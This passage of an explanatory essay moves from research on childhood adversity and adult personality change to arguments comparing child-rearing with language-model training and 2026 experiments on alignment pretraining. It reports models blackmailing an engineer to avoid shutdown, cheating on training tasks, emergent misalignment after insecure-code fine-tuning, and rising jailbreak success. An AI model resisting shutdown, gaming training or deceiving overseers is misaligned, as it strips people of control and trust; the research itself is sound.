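The people with court records of maltreatment only partly overlapped with the people who reported it, as in other research comparing records with memories. Those who remembered maltreatment were also more than five times as likely to have behavioural problems such as antisocial personality disorder, which is closer to character than depression is.

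Danese thinks the maltreatment itself may matter less than how the victim experienced it and thinks about it now. If so, therapy that changes how people think about their childhoods could reduce the harm. But the participants described their childhoods and their symptoms at the same age, so their symptoms may have affected how they remembered their childhoods. People with documented maltreatment who did not report it may also have suffered less of it than those who did, or may not have wanted to discuss it.

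Other research has found the same pattern. Francis, Tsaligopoulou and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective and objective experiences of childhood adversity*, pooled studies that measured adversity using both people's own reports and a more objective source. For maltreatment, the two correlated at only .32. People's own reports predicted psychiatric symptoms after controlling for the objective source (r = .16), but the objective source added little after controlling for the reports (r = .06, with a margin of error from −.02 to .13). *Triangulating evidence on the role of perceived versus objective experiences* describes three studies with a similar result for bullying, where classmates supplied the more objective evidence.

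This finding counts against infant determinism. Nobody can remember being neglected at six months, so if such neglect usually did lasting damage to mental health, people with court records should have been at higher risk even when they reported nothing, but apparently they were not. The argument is limited, though, because the court cases involved children up to about eleven, and the researchers did not compare neglected infants separately.

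### How much adults can change

Researchers can test reversibility more directly by trying to change adults' personalities. In 2017 Brent Roberts and colleagues pooled 207 studies that had measured personality before and after treatment, mostly psychotherapy or medication. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits changed by about .37 standard deviations. Neuroticism fell by .57, and agreeableness and conscientiousness each rose by less than .20.

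Depressed people describe themselves as more neurotic than they usually are, but a 2009 trial with 240 depressed patients suggests that recovery from depression doesn't fully explain why neuroticism falls during treatment. Tony Tang and colleagues compared patients whose depression had improved by the same amount, some on the antidepressant paroxetine and some on a placebo. Neuroticism fell almost seven times as much in the patients taking paroxetine.

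People without a disorder can change too. In a Swiss trial published in 2021, Mirjam Stieger and colleagues gave adults a smartphone app that coached them for three months to change their personality in a way they had chosen. Their self-ratings moved in the direction they wanted by about half a standard deviation more than those of people still waiting to start. The change was still there three months after the coaching ended. Friends and relatives noticed a change in people who had wanted to increase a trait, but not in those who had wanted to decrease one. The participants had volunteered because they wanted to change, so the app might do little for people who don't.

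In the most impressive trial on character, Christopher Blattman and colleagues recruited 999 men in Liberia, mostly in their twenties, many of whom lived by theft or drug dealing. They randomly offered them eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The therapy taught the men to control their impulses and practise living as ordinary members of society. Ten years later, men who had received both therapy and cash were about half as likely as the comparison group to be involved in robbery, drug selling and similar behaviour. Many of the men had grown up during a civil war. The researchers relied mainly on the men's own reports, and a man can stop stealing without becoming more honest in other ways. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that childhood fixes character.

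Jobs and relationships probably change people too, but the evidence is weaker because people aren't assigned to them at random. In a German study that followed young adults for eight years, Franz Neyer and Judith Lehnart found that those who started their first serious relationship became less neurotic. Robert Sampson and colleagues studied men who had been delinquent boys in Boston, and estimated that a man's odds of committing a crime were about 35% lower when he was married than when he was not. But in Norwegian records, most of the fall in men's offending came before the wedding, which suggests that committing fewer crimes may have helped them to marry.

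Later experience can also change people for the worse. Joshua Jackson and colleagues compared young German men who did military service with those who chose civilian service. After their service, the soldiers were less agreeable than the civilian group, even allowing for earlier differences between the groups, and they were still less agreeable five years later. Military service may therefore have helped many of Kauai's delinquents find work without making them more agreeable.

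These changes are compatible with the high stability of adult personality, because most people in long-running studies do not have therapy and keep similar jobs and partners.

### What may remain after a recovery

Sroufe accepts that people can change but, like Bowlby, holds that early history "is never erased". The best-known evidence for this is a 1990 paper by Sroufe, Byron Egeland and Terri Kreutzer on about 190 of the Minnesota children. Among equally troubled preschoolers, those who had done well as infants and toddlers recovered better in primary school, as in the team's comparison of securely and insecurely attached children. Across the whole sample, early history improved predictions of how children would do at school even after the researchers accounted for their recent functioning and current surroundings.

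Measurement error could again produce part of this result. Suppose infancy affects a child's functioning at school only through her functioning as a preschooler, with correlations of .5 between infancy and preschool and .6 between preschool and school. If the preschool ratings have a reliability of .7, a regression that controls for them will still give early history a weight of about .11, although its true direct effect is zero. This happens because early history predicts some of what the ratings miss about the child's functioning in preschool.

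Sroufe's explanation is that early experience has lasting effects that good circumstances can hide but not remove. He illustrates this with a girl he calls Andrea, who suffered abuse and neglect and was the most disturbed preschooler in the study. By ten she was one of the most popular girls at the researchers' summer camp. Her mother had by then stopped drinking and left a violent partner, and mother and daughter had both had lengthy therapy. Yet in interviews Andrea doubted that other children really liked her, or would still like her once they knew her better. As a teenager she became seriously troubled again and harmed herself. She later improved and was doing relatively well in her forties.

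Experiments on fear show how an early expectation could survive later experience that contradicts it. If a rat learns that a tone comes before a shock, and then hears the tone many times without one, it stops freezing. But the fear can return after a few weeks, in a different cage, or after a single unexpected shock. The rat seems to have learned that the tone is now safe without losing what it learned before. A child who comes to trust people may likewise keep an older expectation that they will hurt her. However, adult rats show the same effect, so these experiments don't show that early learning is harder to undo than later learning.

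The idea of a residue risks being impossible to test, because the residue can be described as hidden if Andrea does well and as having surfaced if she does badly. To test it, researchers need to compare people who are doing equally well now but had different childhoods, and see whether a later misfortune harms those with worse childhoods more.

Katie McLaughlin and colleagues came close to this in 2010, with a survey of 34,653 American adults. A major stressful event in the past year was associated with a rise in the risk of depression that was nearly twice as large among people who reported at least three kinds of childhood adversity as among people who reported none. This fits the idea that early experience leaves a residue. But the participants were recalling their childhoods as adults, and the adversity could have happened at any age up to eighteen. People with hard childhoods may also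 have less money and fewer friends to help them when something goes wrong, in which case their vulnerability comes partly from their present circumstances.

Even if a residue exists, someone could live well for decades without it causing any trouble, and later experience might shrink it further.

### Whether some children are more easily affected

Early care may also have lasting effects on some children and hardly any on others. The psychologist Jay Belsky proposed that many of the children psychologists had long assumed were more vulnerable to bad treatment, such as very irritable babies, are more responsive to their surroundings in general, so good care also helps them more. This idea, called differential susceptibility, is the subject of *The Nature (and Nurture?) of Plasticity in Early Human Development*, which argues that psychologists have focused too much on the harm bad experiences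 do and too little on the benefits of good ones.

The two ideas make different predictions about children who receive unusually good care. The numbers in this invented example are adjustment scores, in standard deviations from the average.

| Child | Poor care | Average care | Very good care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −.1 | 0 | .1 |
| Vulnerable only | −.4 | 0 | .1 |
| Susceptible for better and worse | −.4 | 0 | .4 |

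A study that includes only poor and average care can't distinguish vulnerable children from susceptible ones, so it can't test Belsky's idea.

If Belsky is right, average correlations understate how much care matters for some children. For example, if each standard deviation of better care raised adjustment by .40 standard deviations in a quarter of children and by .10 in the rest, the average across all children would be .175, almost the same as the Minnesota correlation between early sensitivity and social competence.

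The evidence from temperament moderately supports Belsky's prediction that children with difficult temperaments are more affected by negative parenting and also benefit more from positive parenting. In 2016 Meike Slagt and colleagues pooled 84 studies of parenting and temperament and found this pattern. For negative emotionality, the tendency to get upset easily, the pattern held only when researchers had measured the trait in infancy. Other aspects of temperament gave no consistent result. Most of the studies were observational, so genes that parents and children share could explain some of the pattern.

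Findings that particular genes make people more sensitive to experience have replicated poorly. In 2003 Caspi and colleagues reported from Dunedin that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with a particular variant of a gene involved in transporting serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Belsky and others later suggested that this variant and a few others also made people more responsive to good experiences. But when Robert Culverhouse and colleagues combined data from 38,802 people in 2018, they found no strong or consistent interaction between the serotonin gene and stress. A year later Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 most studied genes for depression in samples of up to 443,264 people. These genes were no more strongly associated with depression than randomly chosen ones, alone or in combination with adversity.

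Susceptibility could still depend on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, as personality does. But no genetic test can yet identify the children for whom early care matters most, and an irritable temperament in infancy is only a rough guide.

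## How childhood is used in arguments about AI character

Some AI researchers compare training a language model to raising a child, and a few conclude that developers should teach it good values from the start. The comparison goes back to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it instead of programming an adult mind directly. According to *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026), Turing thought an adult mind results from its initial state, education and other experience. People who make the comparison today disagree about how much each matters, and they rely on different claims about children.

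### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate which piece of text is likely to come next. These pieces are called tokens, and each is a word or part of a word. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, the computer compares its predictions with the real next tokens and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error:

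new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

The slope is how fast the error would grow if that weight increased, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. Developers usually train a model in three stages, though they divide the stages differently.

| Stage | Training material | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Vast amounts of text, such as books, news, code and web forums | The model can continue almost any kind of text |
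| Midtraining | A smaller, chosen set of texts, such as stories about AIs that behave well | The model learns more about the chosen subjects |
| Post-training | Conversations between a user and an assistant, with good answers reinforced | The model answers as a helpful assistant |

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why predicting text teaches a model so much. To continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, the model has to multiply. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, it has to represent what each of them wants. After pretraining, a model can therefore write in the voice of almost any character, kind or cruel. In this account, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant.

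Developers mostly use a model's "character" to mean the Assistant's lasting values and ways of behaving. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" in it because a model trained on human text will probably reason with human concepts by default. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid even white lies, but it mostly relies on good judgement instead of fixed rules.

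Carlsmith (2026) told an audience at Yale Law School that the most important use of Claude's constitution is in creating and grading training data. He called it "more a guide to raising the model" than a law. When Future Perfect asked Askell how sure she was that the constitution instils the intended values, she said she wanted "more and better science" (*Claude has an 80-page "soul document"*, 2026).

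### Values from the first token

Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) make the most direct appeal to childhood in *From Model Training to Model Raising*. They argue that a model acquires most of its patterns of reasoning during pretraining, along with whatever values the text contains. In their view, post-training adds only a thin layer of good behaviour, which users can bypass with clever prompts and developers can accidentally damage through further training. They therefore want developers to teach values "from training token 1 onward".

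Aydin and colleagues would rewrite the training text. Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the model would get a first-person account of someone reading it. In another text, a kind grandfather would explain forestry and talk about looking after the land. The texts would progress from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then to hard dilemmas in medicine and law. Existing models would do the rewriting, although their own values come from post-training, which the researchers consider superficial. The researchers reply that such a model behaves well as long as nobody is trying to manipulate it.

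Aydin and colleagues compare a model to a child who needs a stable environment to mature, and suggest that it may already be too late for deep alignment when post-training begins. Childhood supports this claim only if early experience shapes children's values more than later experience does and its effects are hard to undo. They also say that children can become decent people without anyone spelling out the rules. That may be true, but people could learn this way at any age.

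They say they try not to rely too heavily on the comparison with childhood, but that humans are the only example anyone has of aligning a general intelligence. They also argue that if a model learns facts and values from the same texts, the two may be harder to separate later. This part of their argument doesn't depend on childhood, and researchers can test it on models directly.

"Token 1" is probably too early to teach a model anything about honesty. The model can't yet predict even simple phrases, so a story about a truthful scientist can teach it little except which words tend to occur together. Drechsler and Plump raise the separate problem that model raising leaves open how anyone could check which values the model has absorbed.

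### A secure base for a model

In another argument, based on attachment theory, the decisive stage comes after pretraining. On this view, pretraining resembles infancy because the model gets a response to every prediction, much as a baby gets a response to her cries. Developers should establish the model's character next, before the rest of its training, so that everything it learns later builds on that character.

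In the next texts, the Assistant would break one of its values, someone would explain why that mattered, and the relationship would continue, which psychologists call rupture and repair. Finally, developers would test whether the values hold when strangers pressure the model. Supporters add that adults are shaped by early years they can't remember, just as a model keeps the weights produced by training it can't recall.

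This argument depends more on research on children than model raising does. For it to hold, a secure bond in infancy would have to last and help people keep their values under pressure. But infant attachment only weakly predicts attachment at eighteen. In one small study, secure infants tended to become more agreeable adults, but agreeable people aren't necessarily good at resisting pressure. The proposed order of training might still work for a model, for reasons unrelated to attachment.

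"Early" also means different things in the two proposals, as it does across studies of children. Aydin and colleagues use it to mean the first token, while in the attachment argument it means a point after the model has processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### Parenthood as a working example

In Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths makes a more modest comparison. He describes parenthood as "a kind of proof of concept" for aligning AI, because every generation has had to pass its values on to new minds that will eventually take over.

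This only requires parents, or a whole society, to succeed often enough, and the early years need not be special. Twin studies don't count against that, because a lesson nearly every family teaches, such as that murder is wrong, could work on nearly everyone without making people differ. They are a bigger problem for the idea that particular parents can give their child a particular character, which is closer to what an AI developer is trying to do.

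Parents face some of the same difficulties as developers. Griffiths once praised his young daughter for sweeping up chips from the floor. She smiled, tipped them out and swept them up again to get more praise.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI’s Deepest Dilemmas*, agrees that caregivers already deal with the alignment problem. But she stresses that children can change or reject the values they receive, and that this helps each generation cope with new circumstances. Parenthood may therefore demonstrate a kind of alignment that many developers don't want. Anthropic allows Claude to refuse orders it finds wrong, but asks it not to resist being corrected or shut down. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) is closer to Gopnik's view, recommending that developers guide an AI strongly at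 first and gradually relax that guidance as it matures.

Marks and colleagues use children to make a narrower point about how a single lesson generalises. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act. Similarly, models that learned to write insecure code when users hadn't asked for it went on to express a wish to harm people. Models trained on the same code did not become broadly harmful when the user had requested insecure code. This argument assumes only that children learn from what an action means in its context, which could be equally true of young children and teenagers.

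### The reply from human nature

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superhuman AI with present methods would lead to human extinction. A page of its online supplement, *Can’t we just train it to act like a human?*, rejects the comparison with child-rearing. It argues that babies aren't blank slates, and that they respond to kindness and moral lessons as they do because of how human brains work. An AI has a different structure and origin, so the same upbringing would affect it differently. The page also cites the Soviet Union's failure to create a selfless "New Soviet Man" as evidence that even human nature can't be moulded at will.

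The Soviet example is weak because a political campaign is not a controlled test of upbringing. Twin studies are better evidence against the blank slate, but the argument depends on what people have in common, which heritability doesn't measure. If every child were born with an equally strong urge to play, the urge would be entirely innate, yet its heritability would be zero.

In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, Scott Viteri argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, training data and procedure matter more than hardware and architecture, so alignment researchers should try to be good parents. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies that most children learn to get on with others because they already want to play, whereas a chess program in a loving home would just look for a chessboard. He adds that a text predictor given an internal signal meaning "I am hungry" would learn to ignore it,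 because the signal wouldn't help it predict what other people say. Viteri accepts that programmers have to build something in, but thinks a little would be enough.

AI models lack human nature, but human writing might supply a substitute. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that models represent the Assistant's traits in the same way as the traits of people in their pretraining text. If so, a lesson in kindness could affect the Assistant much as it would affect a person, because the model has learned how kind people behave. The supplement's answer is that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. This is a good argument about feelings but a weaker one about conduct, because users could rely on an AI that acted honestly in every situation, watched or unwatched, even if its honesty was an imitation. However, the imitation might fail in situations unlike those in training.

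One experiment suggests that post-training changes more than what the Assistant says. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message about a coin toss, in which heads meant a puzzle about dice and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. In similar tests, the version with only pretraining typically favoured neither side. The Assistant's preferences may have spread through the model, or something other than the Assistant may be steering it. Marks and colleagues say that such results don't settle how much of a model's behaviour its character explains.

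### Differences that affect what can transfer

Whether a finding about children could apply to a model depends partly on what each starts with. A child inherits genes, while a model starts with random weights and a learning method that people designed. When pretraining begins, the model therefore has fewer inborn tendencies than any baby. But by the start of post-training, it has absorbed a vast amount of human knowledge and many characters, and is more like an experienced actor than an infant. Someone who compares post-training to childhood has to treat pretraining as part of the model's inheritance.

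Parents choose only some of a child's experiences, and those who give attentive care also pass on their genes. Developers can choose all of a model's training text and assign different texts to different models at random, so they can avoid the confusion between genes and care in Nora's case. But nobody can read all the training data. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that it includes many stories in which AIs rebel against humanity, and that these could affect how models behave.

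Children also influence their surroundings, as when an irritable toddler provokes harsh treatment. A model can't do this in ordinary pretraining, because the next token in the text is the same whatever it predicts. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so what the model tries affects what it learns. Amodei describes an experiment in which Claude cheated on training tasks after being told not to, and then behaved destructively in other ways too. Anthropic solved the problem by changing the instructions to invite the cheating, much as a child in a school play has permission to act the bully.

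The difference between people and AI models is larger after a model is released. People go on learning from their friends, jobs and partners, which can keep a trait in place or change it. A released model's weights normally stay the same until developers train it again, although the text of a conversation can change its behavior within that conversation.

People become more settled as they grow up, and some animals have sensitive periods that biology largely controls. Developers set the schedule for a model's learning rate, usually raising it briefly at the start and then lowering it. In the simple formula above, if the learning rate is a tenth as large, the same error moves a weight only a tenth as far. But developers can raise the rate again whenever they like. Large early steps also may not have a lasting effect, because later steps can overwrite them.

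How easily a network learns depends on more than the schedule. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed that standard networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they train on a long series of new tasks. Regularly resetting a few little-used units prevented this. Researchers can also give copies of one model the same texts at different points in training, which separates the effect of timing from the effect of amount. The Romanian studies could not do this.

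Developers can save a model's weights, return to them and train the model differently, which nobody can do with a child. Carlsmith says that Anthropic preserves the weights of models that have seen significant use. Restoring an earlier version removes everything the model learned afterwards, including useful skills. If a flaw arose early in pretraining, the developers would have to repeat most of pretraining, which is expensive. Training the current model further is more like therapy for an adult, and it could leave traces of the old behaviour.

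Copying also changes what a success rate means. Amodei points out that some people cause severe harm even though their parents taught them good values, and that many AI systems may derive from a few base models. If a way of raising children works for 95 in 100, the other five live among 95 people who turned out well. If a company trains one model with a method that works 95% of the time, there is a 5% chance that every copy has the same flaw.

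## Whether early training leaves a lasting mark on language models

In 2026 several teams trained the same language model more than once, changing only one thing each time, to test whether early training has lasting effects. They found that the text a model reads in pretraining can change how it behaves after post-training. The evidence that adding the text earlier works better is mixed, because adding it near the end of pretraining sometimes works just as well. None of the experiments shows an effect that later training can't undo, and training on a fairly small amount of bad advice can make an otherwise well-behaved model behave badly.

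### Reading about well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of them in midtraining. For some models, they added invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, about AIs facing tempting choices. These documents made up about 1% of the text. The AIs behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

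The researchers then gave every model the same post-training and tested it on questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to its developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The second answer is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers want. A model guessing at random would give the misaligned answer half the time.

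The table covers the 2,671 questions whose situations also appeared in the invented documents. After post-training, the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Text about AIs | Tokens added | Misaligned answers before post-training | Misaligned answers after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | None | 45% | 34% |
| Most text about AIs removed | None | 31% | 28% |
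| Good AIs, throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 9% |
| Good AIs, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 14% |
| Good AIs, last 1% only | 0.5 billion | 1% | 9% |
| Bad AIs, throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AIs, midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 42% |
| Bad AIs, last 1% only | 0.5 billion | 74% | 43% |

The gap between 9% and 34% is good evidence that pretraining text can affect later behaviour. The gap was about as large (7% against 31%) on 1,503 questions with no matching documents, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

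The effect of pretraining may be less durable than it looks, because the post-training it survived barely addressed the relevant behaviour. The safety examples in post-training mostly taught models to refuse dangerous requests from users, and included little about AIs that deceive people or seek power. OLMo-2, an open model of about the same size that was not trained on the invented documents, gave misaligned answers to only 8% of the same questions, so a model can have a low rate of misaligned answers without them.

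Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, because each took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, so they couldn't measure how much two identical runs would differ by chance. They also tested the models by having them choose between two written answers, which is very different from acting well over weeks of work. The documents barely changed the models' scores on a Big Five personality test, which suggests that the models learned something fairly specific about how AIs behave in a crisis.

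The study gives little support to the idea that training has a special effect when it comes early. A model trained on documents about good AIs only in the last 1% of training got about a tenth as many of them as a model trained on them throughout, yet both finished at 9% (lower is better). With a plainer prompt, the model trained on them throughout did slightly better (13% against 15%).

### Reading about badly behaved AIs

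Before post-training, the model that had read about bad AIs throughout did slightly worse than the model trained on ordinary text. After post-training, it gave misaligned answers to 21% of the questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model and 28% for the model that had read little about AIs. It also gave the fewest misaligned answers to questions with no matching documents. The effect of early reading therefore did not simply carry over into later behaviour. A developer who had ranked these models before post-training would have got their final order wrong, so early behaviour can be a poor guide to later behaviour even when the later training is identical.

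Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has learned clearly what bad behaviour looks like is easier to train out of it. This may be right, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. Models trained on text about bad AIs only near the end finished at 42 or 43%, well above the ordinary model. The model trained on such text throughout also began to improve early in midtraining, before post-training, although the share of bad examples in its training data had not changed. The researchers have no clear explanation for this.

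Timing may not explain the difference between 21% and about 42%, because the amount of text changed too. The model with the better result was trained on about eleven times as many documents about bad AIs. To separate the effects of timing and amount, someone would have to spread 0.5 billion tokens over the whole of training, or put 5.5 billion at the end.

These results complicate Dario Amodei's worry about stories in which AIs rebel. Removing most text about AIs from the training data helped a little. Adding millions of bad examples from the start of training helped more, but adding them late did harm.

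### The same text, early or late

A newer experiment keeps the amount of text the same. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested a proposal by Roland Aydin, one of their co-authors, to teach values "from training token 1". They wrote a constitution for their model and had another AI comment on about 10% of the training documents from the point of view the constitution described. The comments were in the first person and averaged 53 tokens. For example, a document about a fraud might include a short reflection on honesty partway through.

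The researchers included these reflections throughout one model's pretraining, but only in the final phase of another's. Both models then had the same post-training, on answers written in the same voice as the reflections. The researchers ran this comparison at two scales, first with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, then with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens.

The models were tested on moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training, such as whether an AI that discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug should report them. The model trained on the reflections throughout chose the risky option less often than the one given them only late, by about 4 percentage points at the smaller scale and 19 at the larger. The late reflections did not improve the larger model's choices at all. On difficult questions about the constitution, the advantage of longer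 exposure grew with scale from about 7 points to 14.

This is the best evidence so far that the timing of moral lessons matters in a language model. But most of it comes from one pair of models at the larger scale, and two scales are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also judged the models by the probability they gave to each listed answer, not by what the models wrote or did.

"From token zero" is also misleading, because the model that started early kept training on reflections until the end of pretraining. Its advantage could come from the early start or from seeing reflections in many contexts over a long period. The studies of Romanian orphans had a similar problem separating timing from amount. A fair test of early timing would give one model all its reflections in the first third of training and another model all of them in the last third. None of the experiments described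 here includes a model whose relevant training came early and then stopped.

The best timing also depended on the behaviour. For resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful, training on the reflections only at the end worked at least as well as training on them throughout. Patrick Bateson's warning against generalising from one sensitive period to another seems to apply to models too.

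Even the early advantage depended on later training. When Minder and colleagues post-trained the model on ordinary answers instead of answers in the voice of the reflections, the benefit on moral dilemmas did not appear. The early lessons had changed the model, but post-training had to connect that change to the assistant users talk to.

Another test shows that the model retained something from pretraining. The team removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model that had read the reflections in pretraining still cited those articles, at 21% of its normal rate on average, while a model that had never read the reflections did not cite them at all.

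### Whether early lessons are harder to forget

Fine-tuning, in which a company trains a finished model further on the company's own data, often causes the model to lose some of what it learned earlier. If the model kept more of what it learned in pretraining than of what it learned in later stages, that would be a form of lasting early influence.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, tested this with texts about music. They pretrained models with 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens, post-trained them on the music texts, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. For some models, the pretraining data also included some of the music texts. All the models predicted musical text about equally well after post-training, but those with early exposure lost less of this ability during the chemistry fine-tuning.

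The models with early exposure had also been trained on more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment that held the total fixed. Moving more of the music text into pretraining made a model worse at music straight after post-training, but better after further training on chemistry. The researchers conclude that it is best to divide the material between the two stages. This is evidence that timing matters apart from amount, though the experiment measured how well models predict text about music, which is far from character.

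They explain the effect with a simplified network of two layers. Suppose the network's grasp of some feature of music is the product of two weights, u and v, one in each layer, and that its ideal value is t. If the error is (t − uv)²/2, then

slope of the error for u = −(t − uv) × v

slope of the error for v = −(t − uv) × u

Training changes each weight in proportion to its slope. If pretraining leaves the weights u and v at zero, both slopes are zero and post-training can't move either weight. The network can then fit the music only by changing features that other subjects also use, and later training on chemistry overwrites those changes. A little music in pretraining moves u and v away from zero, so post-training can build on them. Chemistry text doesn't contain the musical feature, so training on it doesn't change these weights.

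In a real network few weights would be exactly zero, so late learning would be slower but still possible. The explanation also applies only when the later training is on an unrelated subject. If u and v represented honesty, training the model to lie would act on them directly, and an early start would give much less protection.

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) added specialised texts to the pretraining of models with 1 billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on the same texts. Compared with fine-tuning alone, this lowered the final prediction error by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for mathematical proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. But the models given the texts during pretraining were trained on them up to 33 extra times, so the comparison can't separate the effect of timing from that of repetition.

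Another of their results separates the two better. With a smaller collection of 30 million tokens of music, they tried mixing in the music at several rates throughout 200 billion tokens of pretraining. They also tried adding it only in the last 20 billion tokens, where it made up 1% of the text. That late mixture contained 200 million tokens of music, counting repeats, the same amount as in one of the early mixtures, which had 0.1% music throughout. The late mixture did better than any of the early ones. With a collection ten times as large, starting early worked well. So earlier is not always better, even for plain knowledge.

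The evidence on safety training is also mixed. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety material at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. This material included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, and examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests. Before adding it, they trained the models only on text that a filter had classified as safe.

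When the models wrote text in the usual way, the later starts generally gave the safest results. After a further round of training on school mathematics, the model that had started at 20% was the safest. Starting at the beginning worked best only with a method that checks several possible continuations and discards those the model itself classifies as likely harmful.

Models that started on safety material earlier also saw more of it, so the model that started at the beginning should have done best on every measure if only timing or only quantity mattered. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn basic language and facts before it can learn from safety material. They haven't tested this explanation, but it fits the objection that a model at the very start of training can't yet understand a story about honesty.

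Minder and colleagues also tested forgetting by training their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models became worse at following the constitution and at moral dilemmas, but the effects of early reflections were somewhat more durable, and the models that had them still did better than the others. Every model also became much easier to jailbreak. One simple type of attack had worked about 2% of the time and now worked 20 to 60% of the time. Mixing 3,000 of the old safety examples into the chemistry training prevented almost all of this damage, whether the reflections had come early or late.

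### How a little bad advice can spread

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The fine-tuned model went on to express a wish to harm people. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in many other ways.

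In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect in a much larger model, with 120 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations in which an assistant gave dangerous advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. The model then gave risky advice in 49% of new conversations on those subjects. Its rate of misaligned behaviour averaged 41% across six broader tests, which covered things like deception and power-seeking.

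The team also tested whether earlier training could limit the damage. Before the fine-tuning, they trained some models on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special mode with an invented name. During the fine-tuning, they told these models in the prompt that they were in this mode. Afterwards, without the invented name in the prompt, the rates were 21% for risky advice and 17% on the broader tests. A model that got the same prompts without having been trained on the documents showed no such benefit, so the earlier training caused the difference.

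However, the protection did not hold up consistently in models with 30 billion and 550 billion weights, and prompts that resembled the special mode could still bring back the bad behaviour. Telling the model during fine-tuning that it was an assistant that gives harmful advice was much simpler and worked at least as well. O'Brien and colleagues therefore show that what a model learns at one stage can affect how it generalises at the next, but not that the earlier stage is the best place to intervene.

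Emergent misalignment is strong evidence against the idea that earlier training fixes a model's character. Tice and colleagues found that training their models on text about good AIs did not prevent it. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its good behaviour.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Late training can also improve a model's behaviour broadly, though it often fails to. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a known fault in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different kinds of conversation and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

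| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also discusses its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The content of the training data mattered far more than the amount. The conversations in the last row were much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of close imitations of the tests, and the model trained on them also did better in a wider automated check of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial, since the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19% when the team left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution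 more closely.

In another experiment, the researchers took a model that had completed only pretraining and trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The gains from such documents survived later reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues had much less success with stories, and they attribute this partly to how much of a story's text is plot and scenery. Their models were also smaller, and their more successful documents closely matched the test questions.

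The study shows that a model's behaviour can still change a great deal after pretraining, but the evidence comes from fictional tests on older models, run by the company that made the models. The study didn't compare early and late training, so it can't show which is better.

Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His account is consistent with that of Kutasov and colleagues, whose first attempts failed in this way before they found some training that generalises well.

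### Selecting a character

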